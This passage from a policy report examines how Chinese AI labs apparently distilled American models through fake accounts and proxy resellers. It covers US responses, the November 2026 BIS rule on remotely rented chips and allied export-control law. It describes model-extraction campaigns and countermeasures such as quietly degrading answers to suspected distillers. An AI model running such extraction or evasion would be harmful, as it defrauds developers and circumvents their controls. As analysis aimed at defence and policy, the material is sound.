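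CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, that the 16 million exchanges of February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1, which means training it to imitate good answers. If the three labs had taken equal shares, each would have collected between 8 and 21 times that amount.

In February, Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. By Lambert's method, that would be at most about 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. These exchanges are therefore weak evidence about how DeepSeek built R1, though Anthropic may have missed others, and OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much better evidence of distillation on a scale that could matter. So are DeepSeek's later requests to Claude, because in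 two weeks of July it sent about eighty times as many as Anthropic had found in February.

The number of exchanges a lab collects does not alone determine how much it gains from distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a March memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with a weaker model's earlier training and do not always improve the weaker model. It adds that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. CNAS counters that a lab can use the stronger model to grade the attempts, and judging whether a long piece of software works takes a very capable grader. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

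CNAS also takes the fact that competitive Chinese companies keep distilling as evidence that distillation works, since continuing would otherwise be "a remarkable strategic error". This inference is reasonable but limited. IAPS describes the expected cost to the labs as trivial, and a company will keep using a cheap method even if it gains only a little.

The size of the gap is another rough check. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. A follow-up IAPS memo cites a British government estimate of about eight months for open-weight models this year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign that distillation has closed the gap, even though the campaigns grew enormously in between. Distillation may have kept the gap from widening. The British government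 also thinks that frontier capabilities now double every four months instead of every eight, so a constant eight-month lag now amounts to two doublings instead of one.

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them "groundless" and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry (Satter, *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*, 2026). DeepSeek has previously said that V3 was trained on data collected from the web, and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Beijing also promised "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to contain Chinese AI (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated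 distillation attacks*, 2026).

The same article raises an objection that allied governments are likely to hear at home. American developers trained their models on pirated books and scraped web pages, and an American lab, Thinking Machines, reportedly used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data. These practices make it harder to ask a French or Japanese parliament to treat copying a model's answers as theft, though they don't excuse the use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

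### Ownership tests for subsidiaries

Until September 2025, Anthropic restricted access mainly by a customer's location, so a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic then barred companies controlled by owners in countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, wherever those companies operate. The bar includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

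BIS adopted a similar test for its own lists in the same month. Under its Affiliates Rule, a foreign company automatically faces the same restrictions as its owners if companies on the Entity List, or on certain other American lists, own at least 50 per cent of it. Before that, a separate subsidiary escaped the restrictions if it was not on a list. According to Just Security, listed Chinese technology companies have set up unlisted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

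BIS adds listed owners' stakes together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30 and 20 per cent of a third, which is then covered. Restrictions also pass down in full through each layer of ownership. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a Hong Kong holding company that owns half of a Singapore firm, the listed company's economic interest in the Singapore firm is only 30 per cent. The Singapore firm is still covered, because the holding company is itself covered and its whole 50 per cent stake counts.

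The BIS test depends on ownership, not control, so the rule does not cover a firm if a listed company owns 45 per cent of it and appoints most of its board. American exporters would still be wise to ask more questions about such a firm.

The Affiliates Rule is suspended through 10 January 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Beijing (BIS, 2025), and extended the suspension shortly before the year ended to match an extension of the truce. In return for the suspension, China agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS has not changed the rule's text, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the requirements will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

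Anthropic would refuse the invented Singapore company because a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of it. BIS would restrict it only if the parent were on one of the lists and the rule were in force. Even then, the restriction would apply to items such as chips, and it is unclear whether it would cover hosted access. A listing does little by itself. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, and eighteen months later Zhipu was sending Claude millions of requests.

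Neither test works on a company that hides its owners, as MiniMax's shell company did. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts and ban those that do not supply it, but the host government, unlike Anthropic, can search a company registry that is closed to the public. But Washington has shown that it will give up its own ownership test in exchange for minerals, so it is awkward to ask Singapore or Japan to enforce one at some cost to their business with China.

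### What Washington has asked of allies

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios issued a White House memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to Open Magazine's *White House Warns of Chinese 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns to Steal US AI Capabilities*, the administration promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help the private sector coordinate, develop good practice for detecting and stopping campaigns, and explore ways of holding those responsible accountable. None of these commitments involves an ally. Lawfare found them underwhelming, and the second IAPS memo, a follow-up to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), notes that Kratsios did not say which legal powers the government would use.

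The next day the State Department sent a cable telling diplomats at American embassies and consulates around the world to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models" with their foreign counterparts. According to Satter, the cable's stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using distilled models and to prepare for possible "follow-up and outreach". A separate protest went to Beijing.

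Foreign ministries that received this message learned that Washington would rather they did not use DeepSeek, but not what their cloud companies or resellers should do or what Washington would give in return. Many Western and some Asian governments had already barred their officials from using DeepSeek over data privacy, so they had little to change in response to the warning.

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went slightly further, writing that distillation merits a coordinated response, including information-sharing among the US government, industry and "allied nations". But they recommended actions only for American AI companies, and no allied agency signed the advisory. The three agencies often recruit foreign co-signatories. In August 2025, agencies from a dozen other countries, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, co-signed their warning about Chinese hacking of telecommunications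 networks. It is not public whether they invited any foreign agencies to sign the distillation advisory.

One recommendation could cause trouble with allies. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), developers may also move suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling the customers. The signs of distillation include heavy use at all hours, but a Japanese manufacturer's automated software might produce the same pattern. A company that buys through an aggregator could also share a connection with a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing why. If allied agencies helped identify suspects, developers might make fewer such mistakes, and customers would have somebody to complain to.

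Congress has focused on punishment. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would assess which companies from countries of concern had carried out extraction campaigns and which proxy operators had helped them. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. According to the Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill's targets at the drafting stage were entities in China and Russia.

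The bill would also create a public list of offenders and a voluntary channel for developers to report campaigns. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

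Some critics think Huizenga's definition of an attack is too broad because it relies on breaches of a developer's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can rewrite whenever it likes. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports a proposal to require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. The article also suggests that the United States agree common rules with Britain, Japan, Canada and France. The narrower definition would make that easier, since fraud is already a crime in all four countries, while breaking an American company's terms of service usually isn't.

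CNAS has the most developed plan for countries that host intermediaries. It wants the State Department to formally press their governments to enforce their own laws against proxy sellers, and to offer technical help to those that lack the means. The Justice Department would make legal-assistance requests about particular operators, and the Treasury would warn banks about the payments. BIS would put the worst proxy sellers on the Entity List, along with foreign aggregators that carry distillation traffic and do not check their customers. CNAS concedes that a listing might not stop an American company from answering a listed firm's requests, so it also asks for emergency sanctions that would prohibit this.

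CNAS's proposals for sharing information are less suited to the problem. CNAS wants an industry forum in which developers, clouds and aggregators exchange coded signatures of suspicious activity, much as social media companies do with terrorist videos. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun to share some information about distillation. But CNAS would open the forum only to companies in the United States. That would exclude a reseller in Singapore, even though the reseller could find out who the customer is more easily than any other company in the chain.

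IAPS also favours using the Entity List, along with a NIST-led set of minimum defences for smaller providers. It also suggests sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets, which can apply to anyone who gave significant support to the theft, including a proxy seller. Just Security considers these sanctions less legally secure, because no court has decided whether a model's answers can be a trade secret. It prefers to escalate in stages, starting with the Entity List, then a ban on selling computing services to the labs, then full blocking sanctions.

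In the last stage, Washington could sanction foreign cloud providers, including those in allied countries, that kept serving the Chinese labs. The providers would have to choose between those customers and access to the American financial system. Just Security warns that Beijing might respond by restricting critical minerals, as it has done before. An allied country would then share the economic damage from a policy its government had not helped design. Beijing could also use its new decree against companies that comply with foreign sanctions.

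## The November 2026 rule on chips rented out by foreign data centres

The United States already regulates foreign companies that rent out American chips, but has only discussed penalties for those that resell access to American models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and binds data-centre operators outside the United States, including in allied countries. No allied government had to agree to it. The December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls, but this rule has no such exemption.

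BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese companies still need a licence to buy advanced AI chips for their offices abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But they could apparently still rent time on the same chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Singaporean and US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, though BIS does not cite it as a reason for the rule.

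### The licence trigger and the 12 million limit

The rule adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a BIS licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre that it knows provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). The requirement also covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A company counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the data centre does this or will do so. BIS will decide applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

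The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing the limit by that figure gives:

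12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. National Law Review also calculated the limit for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
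| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running constantly at full speed, it would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. Chinese companies that stay below the limit can still train smaller models or fine-tune existing ones. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips of each new, more powerful generation.

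On WilmerHale's reading of the rule, BIS counts what a data centre supplies to all covered companies together, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put it over the limit. BIS also adds up "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if the only link is digital. An operator renting Chinese customers 500 H100s at a site in Tokyo and 400 at a site in Sydney would exceed the limit if the two sites balanced work between them, but not if they ran separately.

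The limit does not seem to apply to the total that one customer rents from several unrelated operators, so a Chinese lab could presumably rent 700 H100s from each of five. It would struggle to train one large model on scattered clusters, however, and if it connected them, BIS might well consider them linked.

### Whose computing power counts

The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group, as well as a Chinese carmaker or bank that the United States has never put on any list. The suspended Affiliates Rule, by contrast, applies only to companies whose owners are on an American list.

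BIS also applies the control to customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company, help to train them or provide models to it, according to the rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes. If an Indian contractor rented 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt to build a model for a client in Beijing, the licence requirement would apply even though no Chinese company had an account at the data centre.

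The rule makes one exception based on how the chips are used. A Chinese company can rent any number of chips for a "commercial recommender system", software that only ranks, filters or suggests products or content, as long as the chip supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the definition excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese video company could use the chips to choose each viewer's next clip, but it would lose the exception if the data centre also ran the company's chatbot.

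### Duties that last after the chips arrive

An operator can break the rule without importing anything. If it bought 2,000 H100s to serve European banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence, no matter who first exported the chips. The EAR usually exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but companies that know of a prohibited use cannot rely on that exemption here. Sellers must now warn buyers that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS approval, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

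Sellers also have to find out who their customers' customers are. In earlier guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a warning sign if a company renting out chips could not affirm that its users were not headquartered in China. Now a chip seller must obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, which have to cover direct and indirect ownership or control because BIS wants to stop companies escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre can't or won't supply the details, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. When details are missing, most sellers will probably refuse to ship.

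Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS does not define "significant" here, though law firms assume it means more than 12 million TPP. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

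BIS also announced that part of this restriction already applied. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises anyone who broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to come forward. The one-half test and the 12 million TPP limit catch different data centres. A data centre with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company exceeds one-half but supplies only 6.3 million TPP. One with 10,000 that rents 1,000 to a Chinese company exceeds the 12 million limit but stays well under one-half.

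### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with an American parent do not need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports of what the companies received. The Straits Times calls the result a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips into Singapore freely while local operators apply for licences. Companies from allied countries are also affected. For example, a Japanese operator expanding in Malaysia would need a licence that an American competitor there would not. Section 744.24 gives American companies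 no such advantage, since it applies to their foreign data centres as well.

When BIS reviews applications for the five countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. This gives the five governments a reason to tighten their rules, although better controls would only improve their companies' chances of approval, whereas the chipmaking rule offered a full exemption. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences for most such shipments but already has a presumption of approval, which Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, lacks.

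BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The official summary does not limit these measures to the five countries, so in principle they could apply to Germany or Australia.

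### What an operator in Tokyo, Sydney or Frankfurt has to do

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as good news for data centres in allied countries that the rule does not ban American chips. Even so, their operators have a good deal of work to do:

1. Find out who ultimately owns and controls each customer, and ask any customer that trains or supplies models whom it does this for.
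2. Add up the TPP that covered companies use, across all linked sites.
3. If the total is above 12 million, get a licence by 17 February 2027 or cut the service back.
4. Check whether any one covered company uses more than half of a data centre, and if so get legal advice on whether to report it to BIS.
5. Keep the records, and give chip suppliers enough of them to show that the checks took place.

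Suppose an operator in Frankfurt rents 900 H100s to the German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker, which uses them to train driver-assistance software. Together the chips total 14.2 million TPP. The operator can apply for a licence, or it can take back 143 chips and keep renting out the other 757. If it does neither, it risks losing future supplies of American chips.

An operator with no Chinese customers still has to make the checks, because its next order of chips depends on them. The rule will probably bind most operators this way, because BIS does not need inspectors abroad if Nvidia and the server makers refuse to sell to operators that won't answer questions.

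### Authority, cost and enforcement

The rule's critics doubt that BIS has any power to regulate rented computing. The rule departs from BIS's past advice on cloud computing, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the still unpassed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority.

BIS nevertheless has a stronger legal basis for this rule than the Commerce Department had for its June order on Anthropic's models. Chips are plainly items under the EAR, and a change in how someone uses them within a foreign country is an established kind of transfer. The 90-day deadline is harder to justify. An operator that goes on serving the same customers with the same chips has not moved the chips or changed their use, and WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the new licences would lift. This may be why BIS threatens such operators with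 future export restrictions.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The Straits Times reported that renting chips to Alibaba or Tencent had not been illegal until 16 November, the day the rule appeared. A company that followed that general understanding must now decide whether to report itself for something it reasonably thought was lawful.

According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), BIS issued the rule without consulting the public first, relying on the 2018 export-control statute. It will accept comments until 19 January 2027, two months after companies had to start complying. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, cloud providers and data centres.

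Enforcement is also in doubt. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for publishing no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. It also asks how much diversion the new licences would stop that better enforcement of the old rules would not. The Megaspeed case suggests this is a fair question. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said her government opened its own investigation in February 2025 and later asked Washington for help. It particularly wanted help with the American server maker Supermicro, which she said had given it very little information (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). Singapore's home ministry said American law-enforcement agencies did little to assist.

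The government defends the rule on the grounds that Chinese companies were using data centres in third countries to get round the existing ban on chip sales. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a strong argument for having a rule of this kind, since a ban on buying chips achieves much less if the same companies can rent thousands of them, but it does not show that BIS had the authority to write one.

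The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

### Reactions in Singapore and Malaysia

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has resisted the rule. In a joint statement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure and exploring with American officials "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies" (The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*). Teo then met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for such access.

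Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and offered to help with American checks on companies in Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He said the government knows exactly how data centres there deploy their chips. American officials had already inspected Megaspeed on site in June 2025. However, Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so it can punish a company for a false customs declaration but not for breaking the BIS rule.

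Wong expected the effect on trade to be manageable because most chips that companies book as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 statistics but used only 1 per cent of the chips. Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has told operators to comply and said they will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would give Malaysia its own record of the chips it hosts, which would be useful to BIS.

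### Hosted access to American models

The rule does not require a licence for ordinary hosted access to American models. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore can still buy an account from a reseller and send prompts to Claude or GPT, and the reseller has no new duty to ask who owns the subsidiary. The rule also does not restrict distillation itself.

A partial exception is that BIS counts chips that a customer uses to provide models to a Chinese company. A reseller that rented 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt and ran a model on them solely for Chinese customers would probably trigger the licence requirement, whoever had developed the model. But the reseller would need a copy of the weights, which the leading American developers do not hand out. The big clouds that run those models serve thousands of customers on the same chips, and would probably struggle to measure the share used for Chinese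 customers.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company that needs a licensed operator to rent 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt could rent them in Virginia from an unlicensed one. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close that gap.

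## What allied export-control law can and cannot reach

American officials can threaten a Frankfurt data centre's chip supply, but only German officials can inspect its records or prosecute its managers under German law. Matching controls on model access would therefore need a basis in each ally's own statutes. Most allies already have that basis for model weights, because their governments could require a licence before anyone sends a copy abroad. They have much less power to target a named Chinese lab, and it is uncertain whether their laws reach hosted access.

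In March 2025, Allen and Goldston compared the export-control laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with those of the United States. They sorted controls by whether a government restricts an item, a user, a use or a service. Their comparison left out Australia, and some of the laws have since changed.

### Controls on items, users, uses and services

**Listed items.** A government describes an item on a list, and anyone who exports it needs a licence. The United States controlled model weights this way, under entry 4E091. Every ally in the comparison can list at least some items that no international body has agreed to control.

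General-purpose models need their own entry on export-control lists, because the existing entries probably don't cover them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that software is usually controlled only if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. A model trained to steer a controlled type of drone could qualify, but a general-purpose model almost certainly wouldn't, even if it would also help the drone's designer. Software in the public domain is also generally exempt, and that includes open-weight models.

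**End users.** A government can also restrict sales to named buyers, as the American Entity List does. If the Chinese lab Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, ordered software on neither country's control list from an American and a Dutch supplier, only the American supplier would normally need a licence. As of early 2025, no ally had publicly imposed such a control on Chinese AI or chip companies.

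**End uses.** A government can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of what the buyer plans to do with it. If an exporter learns that a customer wants a model's weights to help design a nerve agent, every ally in the comparison can stop the sale. These rules don't cover a customer who wants the weights to build a rival chatbot, because allies limit them to weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses and, in the EU, covert surveillance.

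**Services.** Some help involves no controlled item. For example, a Dutch engineer might move to Shanghai and tune a Chinese lab's own model on the lab's own chips. In 2022 the United States used a control on services to stop Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. Allies have similar rules but tie them to weapons. They don't regard making advanced chips as weapons work, so they probably wouldn't regard tuning an AI model that way either.

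### The European Union

The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the dual-use regulation. The EU maintains the common list of controlled items, Annex I, and national authorities issue licences and investigate breaches.

The EU can now impose some uniform controls on AI technology, although Allen and Goldston concluded that it could not, and the European Commission had said much the same. Article 17 lets the Commission amend the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted in international export-control bodies. Russia has been blocking new entries in the most important of these bodies, so in September 2025 the Commission added blocked items that member states supported, according to Hogan Lovells. These EU-only entries, known as the 500-series, cover advanced computing chips, quantum technology and chipmaking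 equipment. They bind all 27 member states. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* gives their effective date as 15 November 2025.

The Commission used the same method again this autumn. AEB's *Check your material master* summarises the changes that took effect on 20 November 2026, which include more chips, more chipmaking tools and some information-security software. The additions it describes do not include model weights. The Commission could probably add them in the same way, but only if the member states agreed on an entry first.

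A single member state can act sooner. Article 9 allows it to control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. If the Netherlands listed model weights, three more steps would follow:

1. The Dutch government would notify the Commission and the other member states, giving precise reasons.
2. The Commission would publish the Dutch entry.
3. Under Article 10, the French authorities could then tell a French company that its own export of such weights needed a licence, because the weights might serve a use that threatened public security.

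A Dutch listing would not automatically control weights held in France, because the third step depends on the French authorities knowing about the export. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the Commission's latest compilation of these lists, which has entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Finland's entry covers AI chips, but Lester mentions no category for AI models.

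The public-security test also limits the reasons a government can give. A Dutch minister could reasonably cite a model's ability to break into hospital networks. A listing meant only to protect an American company's lead over Alibaba would be much harder to justify.

Listing weights would give European governments some power over American developers. An American cloud company would need a licence from German authorities to move listed weights from Frankfurt to Singapore, because the weights would be in Germany. The EU can waive individual licences for exports to friendly countries through general authorisations, so a listing need not obstruct transfers to the United States or Japan.

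Hosted access is harder to classify. The regulation's definition of an export includes "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to anyone outside the EU. A government could argue that a company in Frankfurt makes a model available to a customer in Shanghai by letting the customer use it. The definition does not require the customer to learn anything about how the software works, whereas American law requires a "release" of the technology. The better reading is probably still that the customer receives only the model's answers, not the software. A government that adopted the broader reading would face the problem Washington had in June. The licence requirement would apply to a dentist in Oslo as well as to a Chinese lab unless officials wrote an exemption.

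The EU's rules on technical assistance may suit hosted access better. They define assistance to include instruction, advice and "transmission of working knowledge" by electronic means, so a company whose model tells an engineer how to fix a guidance system has arguably provided it. But Article 8 requires a licence only if the authorities have told the provider about a weapons-related use, or if the provider knows of one and the authorities then decide to require a licence. The assistance must normally also concern an item on the common list. These rules might stop a missile factory from using a model, but not a lab from collecting its answers to train a commercial model.

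The military end-use rule covers only equipment and components for making weapons, unfinished products in a weapons plant, and items that go into weapons. An army unit's use of a model to write hacking tools might fall outside all three categories. The rule also applies only to countries under an arms embargo, and the regulation counts only embargoes imposed by certain formal measures of the EU's Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or the UN. The EU's embargo on China goes back to a 1989 political declaration by EU leaders, so it is debatable whether the rule applies to China.

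The basic licensing rule applies when the authorities have told an exporter about a weapons-related use, or when the exporter knows of one and reports it. Luxembourg and Hungary also require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed export. Its technical-assistance rules depend on residence rather than nationality, so helping a researcher from Shanghai who spends a month in Munich can require a licence, while helping a Chinese engineer who lives there does not. For the same reason, a Chinese group's German subsidiary can receive listed software inside the EU without any export taking place.

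The EU can restrict a named company through sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 governments. The EU's dual-use export-control regulation may change. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission asked the public whether the regulation was still fit for purpose, in a consultation that closed on 15 October.

### The Netherlands and Germany

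An update to the Dutch national export-control list that took effect in April 2025 covers software that optimises the production of advanced chips. A minister could add model weights by the same kind of order. Like the controls on chipmaking tools, that order would cover every destination outside the EU, but officials could refuse Zhipu a licence and grant one to a Canadian university without having either on a list.

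Germany has its own control list, backed by the broader Foreign Trade and Payments Act of 2013, which lets the government restrict foreign trade to protect essential security interests, public order or German foreign relations. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they regard their export controls as applying in principle to all countries, and that only sanctions can single out one country. In practice, Germany exempts EU members and other allies from controls on the items it lists on its own.

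Section 6 of the same act is the closest German equivalent to an is-informed letter. The economy ministry can issue an administrative order restricting a particular foreign-trade transaction if the transaction endangers one of the protected interests. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. The act covers dealings with foreigners, not only exports of goods, so the ministry could conceivably restrict one Chinese customer's use of a model hosted in Germany. The government would have to prove a specific danger and defend the order under EU trade law.

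### Japan and South Korea

Japan controls exports of listed technology under Article 25 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and exports of listed goods under Article 48. The trade ministry has used the act to control items outside the international lists, including chipmaking tools in 2023, and could add model weights in the same way. The act covers providing listed technology abroad, but it is unclear whether running a model for a foreign customer counts.

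Japan is better equipped than Europe to control exports to named companies. Its trade ministry keeps a list of foreign organisations that may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, and added 42 in January 2025. The ministry told Allen and Goldston that it also planned a list of military end users. In October 2025 it widened its controls on unlisted items to cover more conventional military uses. These lists still concern weapons, so a lab that only copies American models would not belong on them.

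Japanese law also covers some disclosures within Japan. It has long controlled transfers of listed technology to non-residents, and since May 2022 it has covered transfers to residents under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government employs or pays them. The American rule depends on nationality and immigration status, so a company would usually need no licence to share listed technology with an Indian engineer in Tokyo but might need one in California.

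Before August 2024, South Korea could not easily have added model weights to its export-control list, because its Foreign Trade Act allowed controls only in line with the established international regimes. An amendment added "the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which lets South Korea join a control agreed by a smaller group of countries. South Korea would therefore need partners to list weights, and a request from the United States alone would probably not be enough.

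Korea bases its list of denied parties on UN Security Council sanctions, so a Chinese lab will not appear on it while China holds a veto. Korean law does, however, treat a transfer of listed technology from a Korean to a foreigner as an export, even if both are in Seoul. A separate act requires approval to export 76 "national core technologies", but its purpose is to protect Korean industry, so it would be better suited to stopping the sale of a Korean company's model than to controlling access to an American one.

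### Australia

Australia has moved closest to American law in order to gain access to American technology. As part of AUKUS, its security pact with the United States and Britain, Australia wanted an exemption from American licensing of military exports. Congress allowed the exemption only if Australia had export controls comparable to America's. The Australian parliament passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act in early 2024, the State Department certified in August that the controls were comparable, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

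The Australian act created three offences, which have applied in full since March 2025. A person now needs a permit to:

- give listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia, much like a deemed export
- pass on certain listed goods or technology that have already left Australia, much like a re-export
- help foreigners abroad with military items on the list.

There are exceptions for the United States, Britain and a further 25 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands.

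Australia's defence minister would have to add model weights to the Defence and Strategic Goods List before these controls covered them, but could do so without a new act of parliament. Under the original 2012 act, supplying technology includes giving access to it, for instance by sharing a password. An Australian cloud company that let a customer in Singapore open a file of listed weights would thus be supplying them. A customer who only sends prompts never opens the file, so it is as doubtful here as in Europe that the controls cover hosted access. Australia has no general counterpart to the US Entity List, and would restrict a named lab mainly through sanctions or by refusing permits.

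The AUKUS exemption covers military items licensed by the State Department, so it does not guarantee Australians access to frontier models and did not spare them the June 2026 order, which came from the Commerce Department. It is still a more useful precedent than anything in Pax Silica, because Congress published the condition for the exemption, Australia changed its law to meet it, and the State Department then granted the exemption as Congress had promised.

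### How the laws compare

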